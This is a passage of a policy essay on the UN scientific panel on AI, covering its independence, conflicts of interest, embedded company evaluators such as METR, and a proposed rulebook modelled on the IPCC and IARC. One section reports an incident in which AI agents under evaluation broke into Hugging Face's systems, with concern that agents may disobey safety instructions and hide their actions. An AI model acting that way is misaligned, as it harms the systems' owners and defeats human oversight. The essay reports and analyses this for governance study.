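The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point. This let 40 people finish on time. But the report does not identify which points some members declined to endorse, or how many declined, so readers cannot distinguish a finding that all 40 support from one that several doubt. An IPCC report, by contrast, has to describe significant minority views, and a government that dissents from the International AI Safety Report can have its objection noted.

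The UN (2026) presented the panel's report as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. But a speaker at the opening in Geneva called it the panel's "final report", according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### The reception in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at over 3,000. About 60 ministers came, and 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government sent delegations. Only 117 governments had voted for the panel's members, so the audience included some that had not.

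In the opening plenary, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General Guterres already drew on the report to warn that AI is advancing faster than institutions can adapt, that a few companies and countries control it, and that it can make lies as persuasive as the truth. He then proposed a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

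The proposals were Guterres's own, but listeners could easily confuse the panel's findings with the UN's policies. The panel has to avoid prescribing policy, while Guterres, whose office selected its members and whose staff support it, prescribes policy from the same stage. A government that dislikes the global fund may come to distrust the panel's report as well.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. According to CADE, the recurring themes were the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, the need for computing power and skills, human rights, child protection, and international cooperation. The panel had covered all of these, but its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance",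 as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief's findings.

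The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: an AI with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three had come together in a real system. The panel's default explanation is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods may give agents their own goals, leading them to deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they do.

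The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is sensible because a single incident can show that something is possible but provides little evidence of how often it will occur.

A body that needed governments to approve its text could not have published an assessment so soon. The drawback of this speed is that, as Oweke notes, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version".

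The subject is also close to the limits of the panel's mandate. An agent that can break into a company's servers could be useful to an army, and the panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term diplomats associate with war and peace. Guterres had told the Geneva meeting that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use. If the panel keeps writing about such incidents, some government will probably accuse it of straying into military matters.

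### Criticism of the panel's methods

The most detailed criticism came two days after the Dialogue opened. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel asks readers to trust its members without explaining how they work. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

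They object that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate includes documenting it. They also find its treatment of evidence inconsistent. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. They ask why the report gives catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems more space than the everyday harms of existing ones, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent panel members.

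The first two points are well founded. A panel on AI can hardly avoid using evidence from companies, but it could label it, as the International AI Safety Report does with asterisks. The third point is more debatable, because the preliminary report has separate chapters on human rights and on children, and its summary discusses sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots. But without a stated method for ranking topics, the panel has no good answer to anyone who disputes its ranking.

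Tucker and colleagues also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do in the IPCC. According to a September press release from the panel, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which rules out such filtering, at least formally.

The panel's funding is still partly unclear. Chatham House reported in 2025 that the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms. The donors named in the preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or declarations of its members' interests. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*,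 published in September, Ahmed (2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies.

The panel could answer much of this by publishing rules of procedure, as the speaker in the Assembly asked in February. Neither its *FAQ*, nor its account of how it wrote the preliminary report, nor the announcement of its September brief mentions any. The members must have some working methods, since they finished a report, but outsiders don't know how they resolve disputes or whether a member with a conflict of interest leaves the discussion.

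### No plenary, no voting groups and no observers

Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel has no plenary of governments to approve its text, and unlike the ILO, it does not give organised interests a vote.

| Question | IPCC | ILO | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text? | Authors write it, and governments approve the summary | Governments, employers and workers | The 40 members |
| Who chooses those people? | The Bureau selects the authors | Each government, in agreement with employers and workers for their delegates | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
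| Can one government block a text? | Yes, a summary | No | No |
| Who sets the timetable? | Governments, by consensus | Mostly the Governing Body | The resolution, which requires a report every year |
| What may outside organisations do? | Observers have listed rights | Observers may speak with permission | Talk informally to the panel if it consults them |

The panel has no formal observers under its published rules. Resolution 79/325 does not create observer status, and the *FAQ* does not mention it. On how interested organisations can engage with the panel, the *FAQ* repeats the resolution's wording that the panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, and promises further information on the website.

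States can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly, but they have no right to attend the panel's meetings or to see or comment on drafts. Of the seven rights of participation, which range from attending to vetoing, the resolution gives governments only one that bears directly on the report, the right to nominate experts. Companies and campaign groups have no right to nominate, but their staff could answer the open call.

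Informal consultation is flexible and avoids disputes like the IPCC's over NATO and the Holy See, but it favours people the panel's members already know. An IPCC reviewer can register without an introduction and later read the authors' reply. By contrast, a health ministry or small union with a problem to report to the UN panel has no form to fill in and no way to learn whether anyone read its evidence. Well-known AI companies are less likely to struggle to be heard.

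### Will governments use findings they did not approve?

Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore the findings of a panel isolated from governments. Developing countries argued unsuccessfully for a channel between the panel and governments, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. No government has committed itself to any part of the preliminary report. Delegates can therefore dismiss it as the opinion of 40 people, whereas they would hesitate to question an IPCC summary that their own governments had approved.

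There is some evidence against the warning. The panel's report had a large official audience within a week, and Guterres based a speech on it. Governments' approval is also a weaker commitment than it seems. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of an IPCC report, then helped to keep a climate conference from welcoming that report. And a text that every government could accept might have left out what smaller countries most need to know, such as how far a few states and companies dominate AI. But attention in Geneva is easy to win, and no government has yet had to do anything difficult because of the panel's findings.

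The panel has begun to make up for the missing channel. It promises to take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It plans briefs on child safety, the environment and whether existing rules on AI work. These topics are closer to what governments discussed in Geneva. If states can propose questions but not answers, the developing countries will have got part of what they asked for. But the arrangement depends on the panel's goodwill, and it is unclear how 193 governments would agree on a task without an Assembly vote.

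Governments will face their first real choice about what to do with the panel's findings at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the scientists will present their next annual report. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the September review. Under the resolution, they must take account of earlier summaries of the Dialogue and contributions from other stakeholders, but this instruction doesn't mention the panel's reports. The governments negotiating the common understandings will therefore have no express duty to use the panel's findings.

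## How can AI companies inform a panel without steering it?

The UN AI panel cannot force companies to hand over information, so it depends on what they publish or show to outsiders. Companies know how their models behave before release and what goes wrong when people use them. They also employ or fund many of the experts who could judge that evidence. Oweke notes that industry money shifts AI research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society.

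Companies also have a lot to gain or lose from a panel's findings. A warning about a model could lead to regulation, but a report that it is exceptionally powerful could attract investors. A panel therefore has reason to check a company's alarming claims as carefully as its reassuring ones.

A company can mislead readers without writing anything false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's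 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A panel that had only the public version could have repeated a true statement and left governments with the wrong impression.

### Six ways for a company to take part

| Channel | What the panel could learn | What the company could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Employees as members | How developers build and test models | A colleague who helps decide the text |
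| A vote for companies as a group | What companies will accept | Power to bargain over findings |
| Advisory council | Early news of products and trends | Regular access, and influence over the panel's questions |
| Observer status | Companies' views, as stated in meetings | Early knowledge of the panel's plans |
| Written evidence | Data and documents that others can examine | The choice of what to send |
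| Independent evaluators | Evidence the company does not publish | Control over access and some of what appears |

An AI company employee who sits on the panel can tell the other members that a test is obsolete or that a rival's claim is implausible. But employees usually owe their company confidentiality, so they can offer their judgement more than the company's data. Their company may also punish them for supporting a finding it dislikes. Oweke notes that some companies with staff on the UN panel have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

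Giving companies a vote, as employers have at the ILO, would bring the panel the least information for the influence it gives up, because companies could vote without sharing their data. The ILO's employers kept formaldehyde off the list of occupational diseases by withholding their consent, and a group of AI developers could block a finding about their products in the same way.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested an advisory council for industry, which would keep companies away from the panel's text. The council's value would depend on who sits on it. In July 2026 the news site Common Dreams described the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body convened by the UN and ITU that is separate from the scientific panel. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce, and its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.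 Company leaders can explain where their companies are investing, but a panel would learn more about failed safety tests from the engineers who ran them.

Observer status gives companies less influence, but it also gives the panel little evidence, because statements made in meetings are hard to check. Under the IPCC's rule that observer organizations must be non-profit, the panel would admit the companies' trade associations but not the companies themselves.

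Written evidence is easier to check, provided the panel has something to compare it with. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* criticizes the sources behind the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities. For its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model, the box cites two Anthropic pages and a Mozilla blog post by a participant in Glasswing, an Anthropic project. flyingpenguin calls this a closed circle of interested parties. The complaint is reasonable even if every claim is accurate, because neither Anthropic nor a participant in its project had much reason to play the model down.

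If a panel put the same questions to all the large developers and published the replies, companies would have less control over what information it received. Readers could also see which companies had declined to answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can show outside evaluators evidence it will not publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

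Anthropic gave METR much wider access that October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

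The limits on publication also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The older terms they worked under let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require redactions.

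In November 2026, OpenAI made similar agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

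Anthropic had more power to redact the earlier review but removed nothing, probably because those reviewers had read only the internal risk report. The later team had seen far more of what the company wanted to keep secret. Deeper access improves an evaluator's judgement, but it can make that judgement harder for outsiders to check. That is a serious loss here, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

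The arrangement did let METR disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR says that it runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but the companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic,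 which suggests that it doesn't simply repeat what the company wants. The objection about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access may soften a finding.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that an evaluator cannot simply verify a company's claims as an auditor checks accounts, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that others can develop standards for judging it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face likewise argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

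For a scientific panel, an evaluator's report is much stronger evidence than a company's word, but weaker than a study anyone can examine. The IPCC lets reviewers ask for any unpublished source, and a redacted assessment could not meet that rule. A panel could still cite the assessment, say what was withheld and state lower confidence in the finding. The panel would also be wise to consult more than one evaluator.

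Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) report in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN panel has already cited METR's report on the Hugging Face breach in its September brief on the incident. They object that the brief treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when people at a company had built the agents, given them a fixed goal and left the controls weak. They would rather rely on corporate liability than on technical fixes.

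The panel does discuss liability, and says that applying it to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care. There is also no sign that a company suggested the panel's framing, which matches what Bengio has argued for years. But Tucker and colleagues rightly warn that if a panel learns about incidents mostly from AI companies and the specialists around them, it may explain in detail what the model did and hardly ask who decided to run it that way.

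### What industry and campaigners asked for

In the UN's 2025 consultation on setting up the panel, CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for "equal participation from both member states and non-state actors". It wanted company representatives on the panel because much of the expertise is in the private sector. Under its proposal, a steering committee with one or two members each from governments, industry, academia, civil society and the technical community would run the call for candidates and choose the panel's leaders.

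CCIA's model was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ICANN makes policy for a technical system together with the businesses that run much of it. Running the system is a good reason for those businesses to be involved, but it has little to do with judging research. Governments only advise ICANN's board and have no vote on it, so a close copy would also have given governments less than the equality CCIA proposed.

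CCIA also wanted experts who could offer "pro-innovation approaches" to AI governance. A panel needs people who understand the benefits of AI, but choosing them for their views on regulation would bring a policy dispute into the science.

ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* takes nearly the opposite position on industry. The two organisations, which work on civil society and human rights, proposed a panel of 50 to 100 people from campaign groups, academia, standards bodies, international organisations and states, along with experts nominated by the private sector. No group would dominate. Companies could not pay directly for anyone's participation, but they could contribute to a trust fund that supported independent experts.

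The trust fund is sensible because it separates an expert from any one company. It would not remove industry's influence entirely, since companies would still nominate the experts and pay into the fund. The proposal also shares a weakness with CCIA's, which is that members may feel obliged to defend the sector that supplied them.

The General Assembly accepted neither plan. It reserved no seats for any sector and did not exclude company employees. Global Partners Digital and ECNL had also asked the UN to publish members' declarations of interests. Publishing them would have answered some of the criticism that followed.

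### How the IPCC checks for conflicts

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in 2011, defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strong opinion is not a conflict if the person holding it has nothing to gain from it. The IPCC accounts for such opinions by selecting teams with different perspectives.

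For authors and review editors, the policy works in this order:

1. Before appointment, the candidate fills in a form listing relevant interests, such as jobs, consulting, investments and research funding from companies.
2. The working group's bureau examines the form. A separate committee handles the IPCC's elected leaders.
3. If there is a conflict, the reviewers look for a way to resolve it, for example by having the candidate give up the interest.
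4. If they find none, the candidate cannot serve. The bureau may make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, if it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly.
5. Those appointed report any relevant changes while they serve.

The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, which probably encourages candidates to be frank, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were strict. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. For the UN panel, they favour the European Medicines Agency's approach, together with a standing committee and rules on when a member must step aside.

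Members of the UN panel must also disclose their interests, but that rule covers only the first and last of the IPCC's steps. The UN has not explained who reviews the disclosures or what happens if a reviewer finds a problem.

### The company employees and the Byline Times investigation

The UN's *Panel Members* lists four members whose main jobs are at American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist and a professor at Stanford. It lists nobody with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

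A count of four understates the panel's commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a Chinese laboratory, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing. Several other professors have founded companies. The UN publishes these positions, but not members' shares, consulting fees or research grants. A professor with a large shareholding could have more at stake than an employee whose job is public.

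Readers faced this difficulty the day after the panel published its brief on loss of control, when New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quoted Barral as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral may well be right, and other panel members took the same position. But Google benefits when people are less afraid of AI, and serving in a personal capacity does not remove that interest. Barral could contribute a great deal to a chapter on medical AI and still step aside when the panel compares developers' safety records.

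On 25 September Ahmed published the Byline Times investigation, which alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgement would confirm that ties existed, but not that anyone had failed to manage them or had changed the text.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Four members mainly work for US technology companies | The UN's list of members |
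| The Omidyar Network Fund supports the panel | The preliminary report |
| The report gave no donation amounts or members' declarations | Tucker and colleagues, July 2026 |
| The panel has close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Byline Times' reporting |
| Such ties affected the panel's findings | Inference |

A tie to a donor is also less direct than a tie to a company. To judge how much it matters, a reader would need to know which member or activity received money, how much they received, and whether the donor still stands to profit from the company. The UN could settle much of this by publishing the figures. Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that the missing information was "not evidence of capture", and that still fairly describes what is publicly known.

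The panel's findings don't establish whether it is independent of AI companies. It has warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies and examined an embarrassing incident at OpenAI, which may suggest independence. But Tucker and colleagues argue that stories about uncontrollable agents help companies by making their products seem powerful. Because people can read the same finding as hostile or flattering to industry, the panel would do better to show how it handles its members' interests.

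### Who could speak for the people affected by AI?

The ILO can give employers and workers votes because both have organisations whose membership can be checked. AI companies could probably pass a similar test, because there are few large developers and a trade association can list its members. But the people affected by AI have no comparable organisation.

The people affected by AI include couriers whose accounts were closed by software, patients whose scans are read by it, teenagers who talk to chatbots, and writers whose books were used to train models. Some have never knowingly used AI. Their interests also conflict. For example, a patient may want a hospital to adopt a diagnostic system quickly, while the staff want to slow its adoption.

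Trade unions have the best claim to speak for workers, but their members did not elect them to speak about children's use of chatbots or the treatment of patients. Campaign groups often know more about particular harms. Global Partners Digital and ECNL, for instance, have studied AI governance closely, but the public cannot vote their leaders out. Elected governments have a mandate from whole populations, but many governments are not elected, and some want to protect their own AI companies.

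ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the panel to include affected communities, such as women, migrants, workers and people with disabilities. They asked for money to support participation, because people in these groups often cannot afford to work unpaid. These are good reasons to look for missing perspectives, but naming a group does not establish who may speak for it, and the proposal largely leaves each sector to organise its own nominations.

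If an AI panel gave votes to companies and to affected people, the companies could act together while their opponents argued over who was entitled to the other seats. Companies could also finance friendly groups. ECNL and Global Partners Digital anticipated this in their proposal for the Global Dialogue, which would exclude industry associations and think tanks funded mainly by industry from the "civil society" category.

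Even with a fair way to allocate those votes, voting would suit a negotiation better than an assessment. The ILO's groups trade concessions over rules that will apply to their members. People affected by AI can help a scientific panel without a mandate to represent anyone, because the panel needs evidence from them. It can check a courier's description of how software closed an account without first deciding whom the courier represents.

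## What rules would give a panel a scientific core and non-voting observers?

A panel can take evidence and criticism from governments, companies and campaigners without giving any of them a vote on its findings. The scientists who write the assessment would be the scientific core and make the final decision on its findings, and everyone else would be an observer. The UN AI panel already does part of this, because its members control the text, but it has no written rules for observers. Designers of a fuller system can borrow from a detailed proposal for AI and from bodies that already work in a similar way on food and cancer.

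### The Oxford proposal

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating over the UN panel. The proposal starts from the UN's zero draft, which had an advisory committee of 40 individuals and a committee of 20 experts. It replaces the 40 individuals with 40 states, specifies four working groups and adds two councils for outside advice.

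| Body | Members | Main tasks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 states, which the General Assembly elects for three years | Approve the experts and the annual report | Two-thirds, if consensus fails |
| Expert committee | 15 to 20 experts, for renewable two-year terms | Write the annual report, and appoint and oversee the working groups | Consensus on the annual report, two-thirds on working group reports |
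| Four working groups | 15 to 20 experts each | Report every six months, and on urgent topics in between | Consensus |
| Industry council | Large and small developers, and companies that use AI | Comment on the draft annual report | Unanimity to add a footnote |
| Civil society council | Campaign and community groups | Comment on the draft annual report | Unanimity to add a footnote |

The working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Together with the expert committee, they would have 75 to 100 members, about twice as many as the UN panel has now. Nobody on the expert committee could work for a government or company, or earn significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could serve. Each working group, however, could include up to three people with ties to industry.

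Any state on the council could add a footnote dissenting from a passage, much as a country can join a treaty with reservations. Changing the passage itself would take the support of two-thirds of the council. Morse and colleagues preferred this to the IPCC's consensus rule so that states could intervene on matters of broad concern without delaying an annual report. The industry council could add a footnote only if every member agreed, so a single AI company could block one.

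The council also has to approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could reject the whole document even though they could not change a sentence of it. The proposal leaves open what would happen then. Rejection would do limited harm, because each working group would already have published its own report as a preliminary draft. But states that wanted a sentence removed could use the threat of rejection to win over other states.

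The General Assembly adopted none of the three councils.

### Designs in which outsiders only observe

No published plan for an AI panel seems to make both states and companies observers. Pouget and colleagues come close by proposing an annual report on advanced AI that would give governments almost no say over the text. CCIA wanted company representatives on the panel itself, but it also suggested a yearly plenary where observer organisations could nominate experts.

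Outside AI, governments already use scientific reports that they cannot amend. In the UN's radiation committee, they supply data, commission reports, and review but do not approve the drafts. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science changes slowly, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries have seats on it.

The High Level Panel of Experts on Food Security and Nutrition, which advises the Committee on World Food Security, a UN committee of governments, gives its scientists clearer authority. Under the committee's *Rules and Procedures for the Work of the High Level Panel* (2010), a bureau of member states formulates the question with the experts' help. A steering committee of 10 to 15 experts, who serve as individuals, then appoints a team to write the report. Two outside review editors send the draft to other specialists.

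When the steering committee approves the final text, it may consider only whether the report answers the request, meets quality standards and has gone through proper review. After approval, nobody may make more than minor editorial changes. Governments therefore choose the experts' topics but cannot change their conclusions. Under the rules, a report never represents the committee's official view.

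The strictest published rules for observers come from the cancer agency IARC, which last updated them in March 2026. Observers need relevant scientific credentials and must declare their interests, which the agency publishes with the evaluation. They may not draft text or speak while the scientists are evaluating a substance. At other times, they may speak only when the chair invites them, usually after the scientists have discussed the data.

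IARC also tries to stop observers from influencing the scientists outside the formal discussion. Observers may not contact the scientists before, during or after the meeting, send them documents, buy them drinks or sit with them at lunch. They can send published studies to the agency. If an observer breaks the rules, the agency may ask them to leave, and it may disclose the reason and refuse their organisation a place at future meetings.

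The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complains that IARC "continues to relegate" experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status, as if only they could be biased. It also wanted IARC to take public comments on each evaluation before finalising it and to respond to all of them. The complaint is partly fair, since academics can have conflicts of interest too, but that is a reason to check academics more carefully. The request is a good one, because a company that can't vote should at least be able to find out why the scientists rejected its evidence.

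### An illustrative rulebook

The ten rules below illustrate how these pieces could fit together. Each draws on an existing body or a published proposal, but nobody has adopted them as a set.

1. *Appointment.* An independent committee shortlists applicants from an open call. The Secretary-General proposes a list from these names, and the General Assembly votes on it. The committee comes from a 2025 draft of the UN resolution, which Global Partners Digital welcomed, and the other steps are those the UN used in 2026.
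2. *Scope.* Governments may ask for a report on a particular question, and the scientists help to word it, as on the Committee on World Food Security. The scientists may also choose subjects themselves, as the UN panel does for its thematic briefs.
3. *Nomination.* States and observers may nominate authors and reviewers, but the scientists select them. This is the IPCC's practice.
4. *Comment.* Anyone with relevant expertise may comment on one full draft for six weeks, the minimum for the IPCC's first expert review. Each organisation sends a single set of comments, as governments do in the IPCC.
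5. *Published replies.* The panel publishes every comment with its author's name and the scientists' reply. The IPCC does this after governments accept a report.
6. *Recorded dissent.* Scientists who cannot agree set out both views beside the finding, as the food panel's rules require. A state or other observer may add a signed objection, an idea taken from the footnotes in the Oxford proposal, but it must identify the finding and give evidence.
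7. *Final decision.* The scientists approve the text by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds. The food panel's experts also approve their own reports, and the Oxford proposal uses two-thirds for its expert committee's decisions on working group reports.
8. *Closed sessions.* Observers may watch the scientists discuss evidence and may speak if the chair invites them, as at IARC. They leave before the scientists settle the wording. This is stricter than IARC's rule and closer to that of the IPCC, which bars observers from its Bureau meetings.
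9. *Budget.* The UN's regular budget pays for the annual report, as it pays for the radiation committee. A trust fund with a limit on each donor's share pays for everything else. The limit follows the example of the International Resource Panel, a UN body on the use of natural resources.
10. *Removal.* The chair may suspend an observer who breaks the rules and must publish the reason. A majority of the scientists then has to confirm the decision. IARC discloses its reasons, and the IPCC requires ratification, though by a plenary that works by consensus.

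The appointment rule is meant to stop the scientists from becoming a closed group. Edwards and Goh, in *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, compared six panels and found that several drew their members largely or entirely from names put forward by the panel's own leaders or steering group. They recommend widely advertised calls and active searches for people who would not put themselves forward. A scientific core needs such safeguards more when it has the final say over its text than when someone else must approve it.

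The budget rule is a compromise. Velasco and colleagues observe that regular UN funding has kept the radiation committee stable but limited its size, while voluntary money lets the IPCC do more but makes it depend on donors. Under the rule above, a donor who withdrew could stop a thematic brief but not the annual report. Governments would still control the regular budget, but the General Assembly can settle it by vote, so a single state could not freeze the panel's spending as it can the IPCC's.

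The rules would admit companies directly as observers, whereas the IPCC accepts only non-profit organisations. A developer would have to comment under its own name, and readers could compare what it told the panel with what it told its customers. Its representatives would declare their interests, as the scientists would.

| Right | Scientists on the panel | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
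| Help to appoint the scientists | No | Yes, in the General Assembly | No | No |
| Request a report | Choose their own subjects | Yes | No | No |
| Nominate authors and reviewers | Yes, and select them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attend discussions of evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak in those discussions | Yes | If the chair invites them | If the chair invites them | If the chair invites them |
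| Comment on the draft and get a public reply | Write the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attend when the panel settles the wording | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vote on findings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publish an objection | Beside the finding | In an annex | In an annex | In an annex |

States would give up control over the text, but they would still have more power than other observers because they appoint the scientists, can request reports and provide the core budget.

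### One finding under four systems

Suppose the scientists conclude that AI developers' own safety tests miss serious failures that outside testers catch. The developers and some of their host governments object. Whether the conclusion stays in the report depends on who votes and how many votes it takes to block it. The calculations below assume 40 states or 40 scientists, and that everyone entitled to vote does so.

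| System | Who votes | Votes needed | Fewest votes that could stop the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 40 states | No objection | 1 |
| Oxford council | 40 states | 27 to change the experts' text, and 27 to approve the report | 27 to delete the sentence, or 14 to refuse the whole report |
| ILO proportions | 80 government, 40 company and 40 civil society delegates | 107 of 160 to adopt | 54 |
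| Non-voting observers | 40 scientists | 27 to adopt, if consensus fails | 14 |

Under consensus, one government could refuse the sentence, and the scientists would probably have to soften it until that government gave way.

In the Oxford council, the same government would need 26 others to join it to rewrite any sentence. Without them, it could only add a footnote. This rule protects the text from a small group of states, but not from a large bloc that votes together. The 134 developing countries that negotiated as a bloc over the UN panel make up about 69% of the UN's members. With the same share of the council, they would hold about 28 seats, one more than the 27 needed. They are unlikely to vote together on most technical questions, but they might on how to divide benefits between rich and poor countries.

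With ILO proportions, each state would send two delegates from government, one from companies and one from civil society. The 40 company delegates could not block the finding alone, because governments and civil society would together have 120 votes, but they could block it with 14 others, such as both delegates from seven governments. Because the companies would need so few allies, the scientists would have a strong reason to negotiate with the companies before the vote.

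As non-voting observers, companies and governments would send their objections, and the scientists would reply in public. If the evidence was good, the disputed finding would probably stay in the report, with the objections in an annex. Scientists could still vote to block it. The four members of the current UN panel whose main jobs are at American technology companies would need ten other members to join them to keep the finding out, assuming the conflict-of-interest rules let them vote on it.

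### Would states ignore a text they did not approve?

Governments may take more notice of an assessment they helped to make. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a study of lessons for a new panel on drug-resistant infections, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) argue that the people who have to act on findings should help produce them. Officials who review an IPCC draft learn the science and work out their country's position before the report appears. The IPCC's first chair similarly warned that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers.

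But governments can take part without approving the text. Some specialists whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought it would be enough for governments to approve the outline and review the drafts, and De Pryck noted that the report's authors could then have the final say on the text. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments' role in selecting experts and setting the scope. The illustrative rulebook gives governments a role in both.

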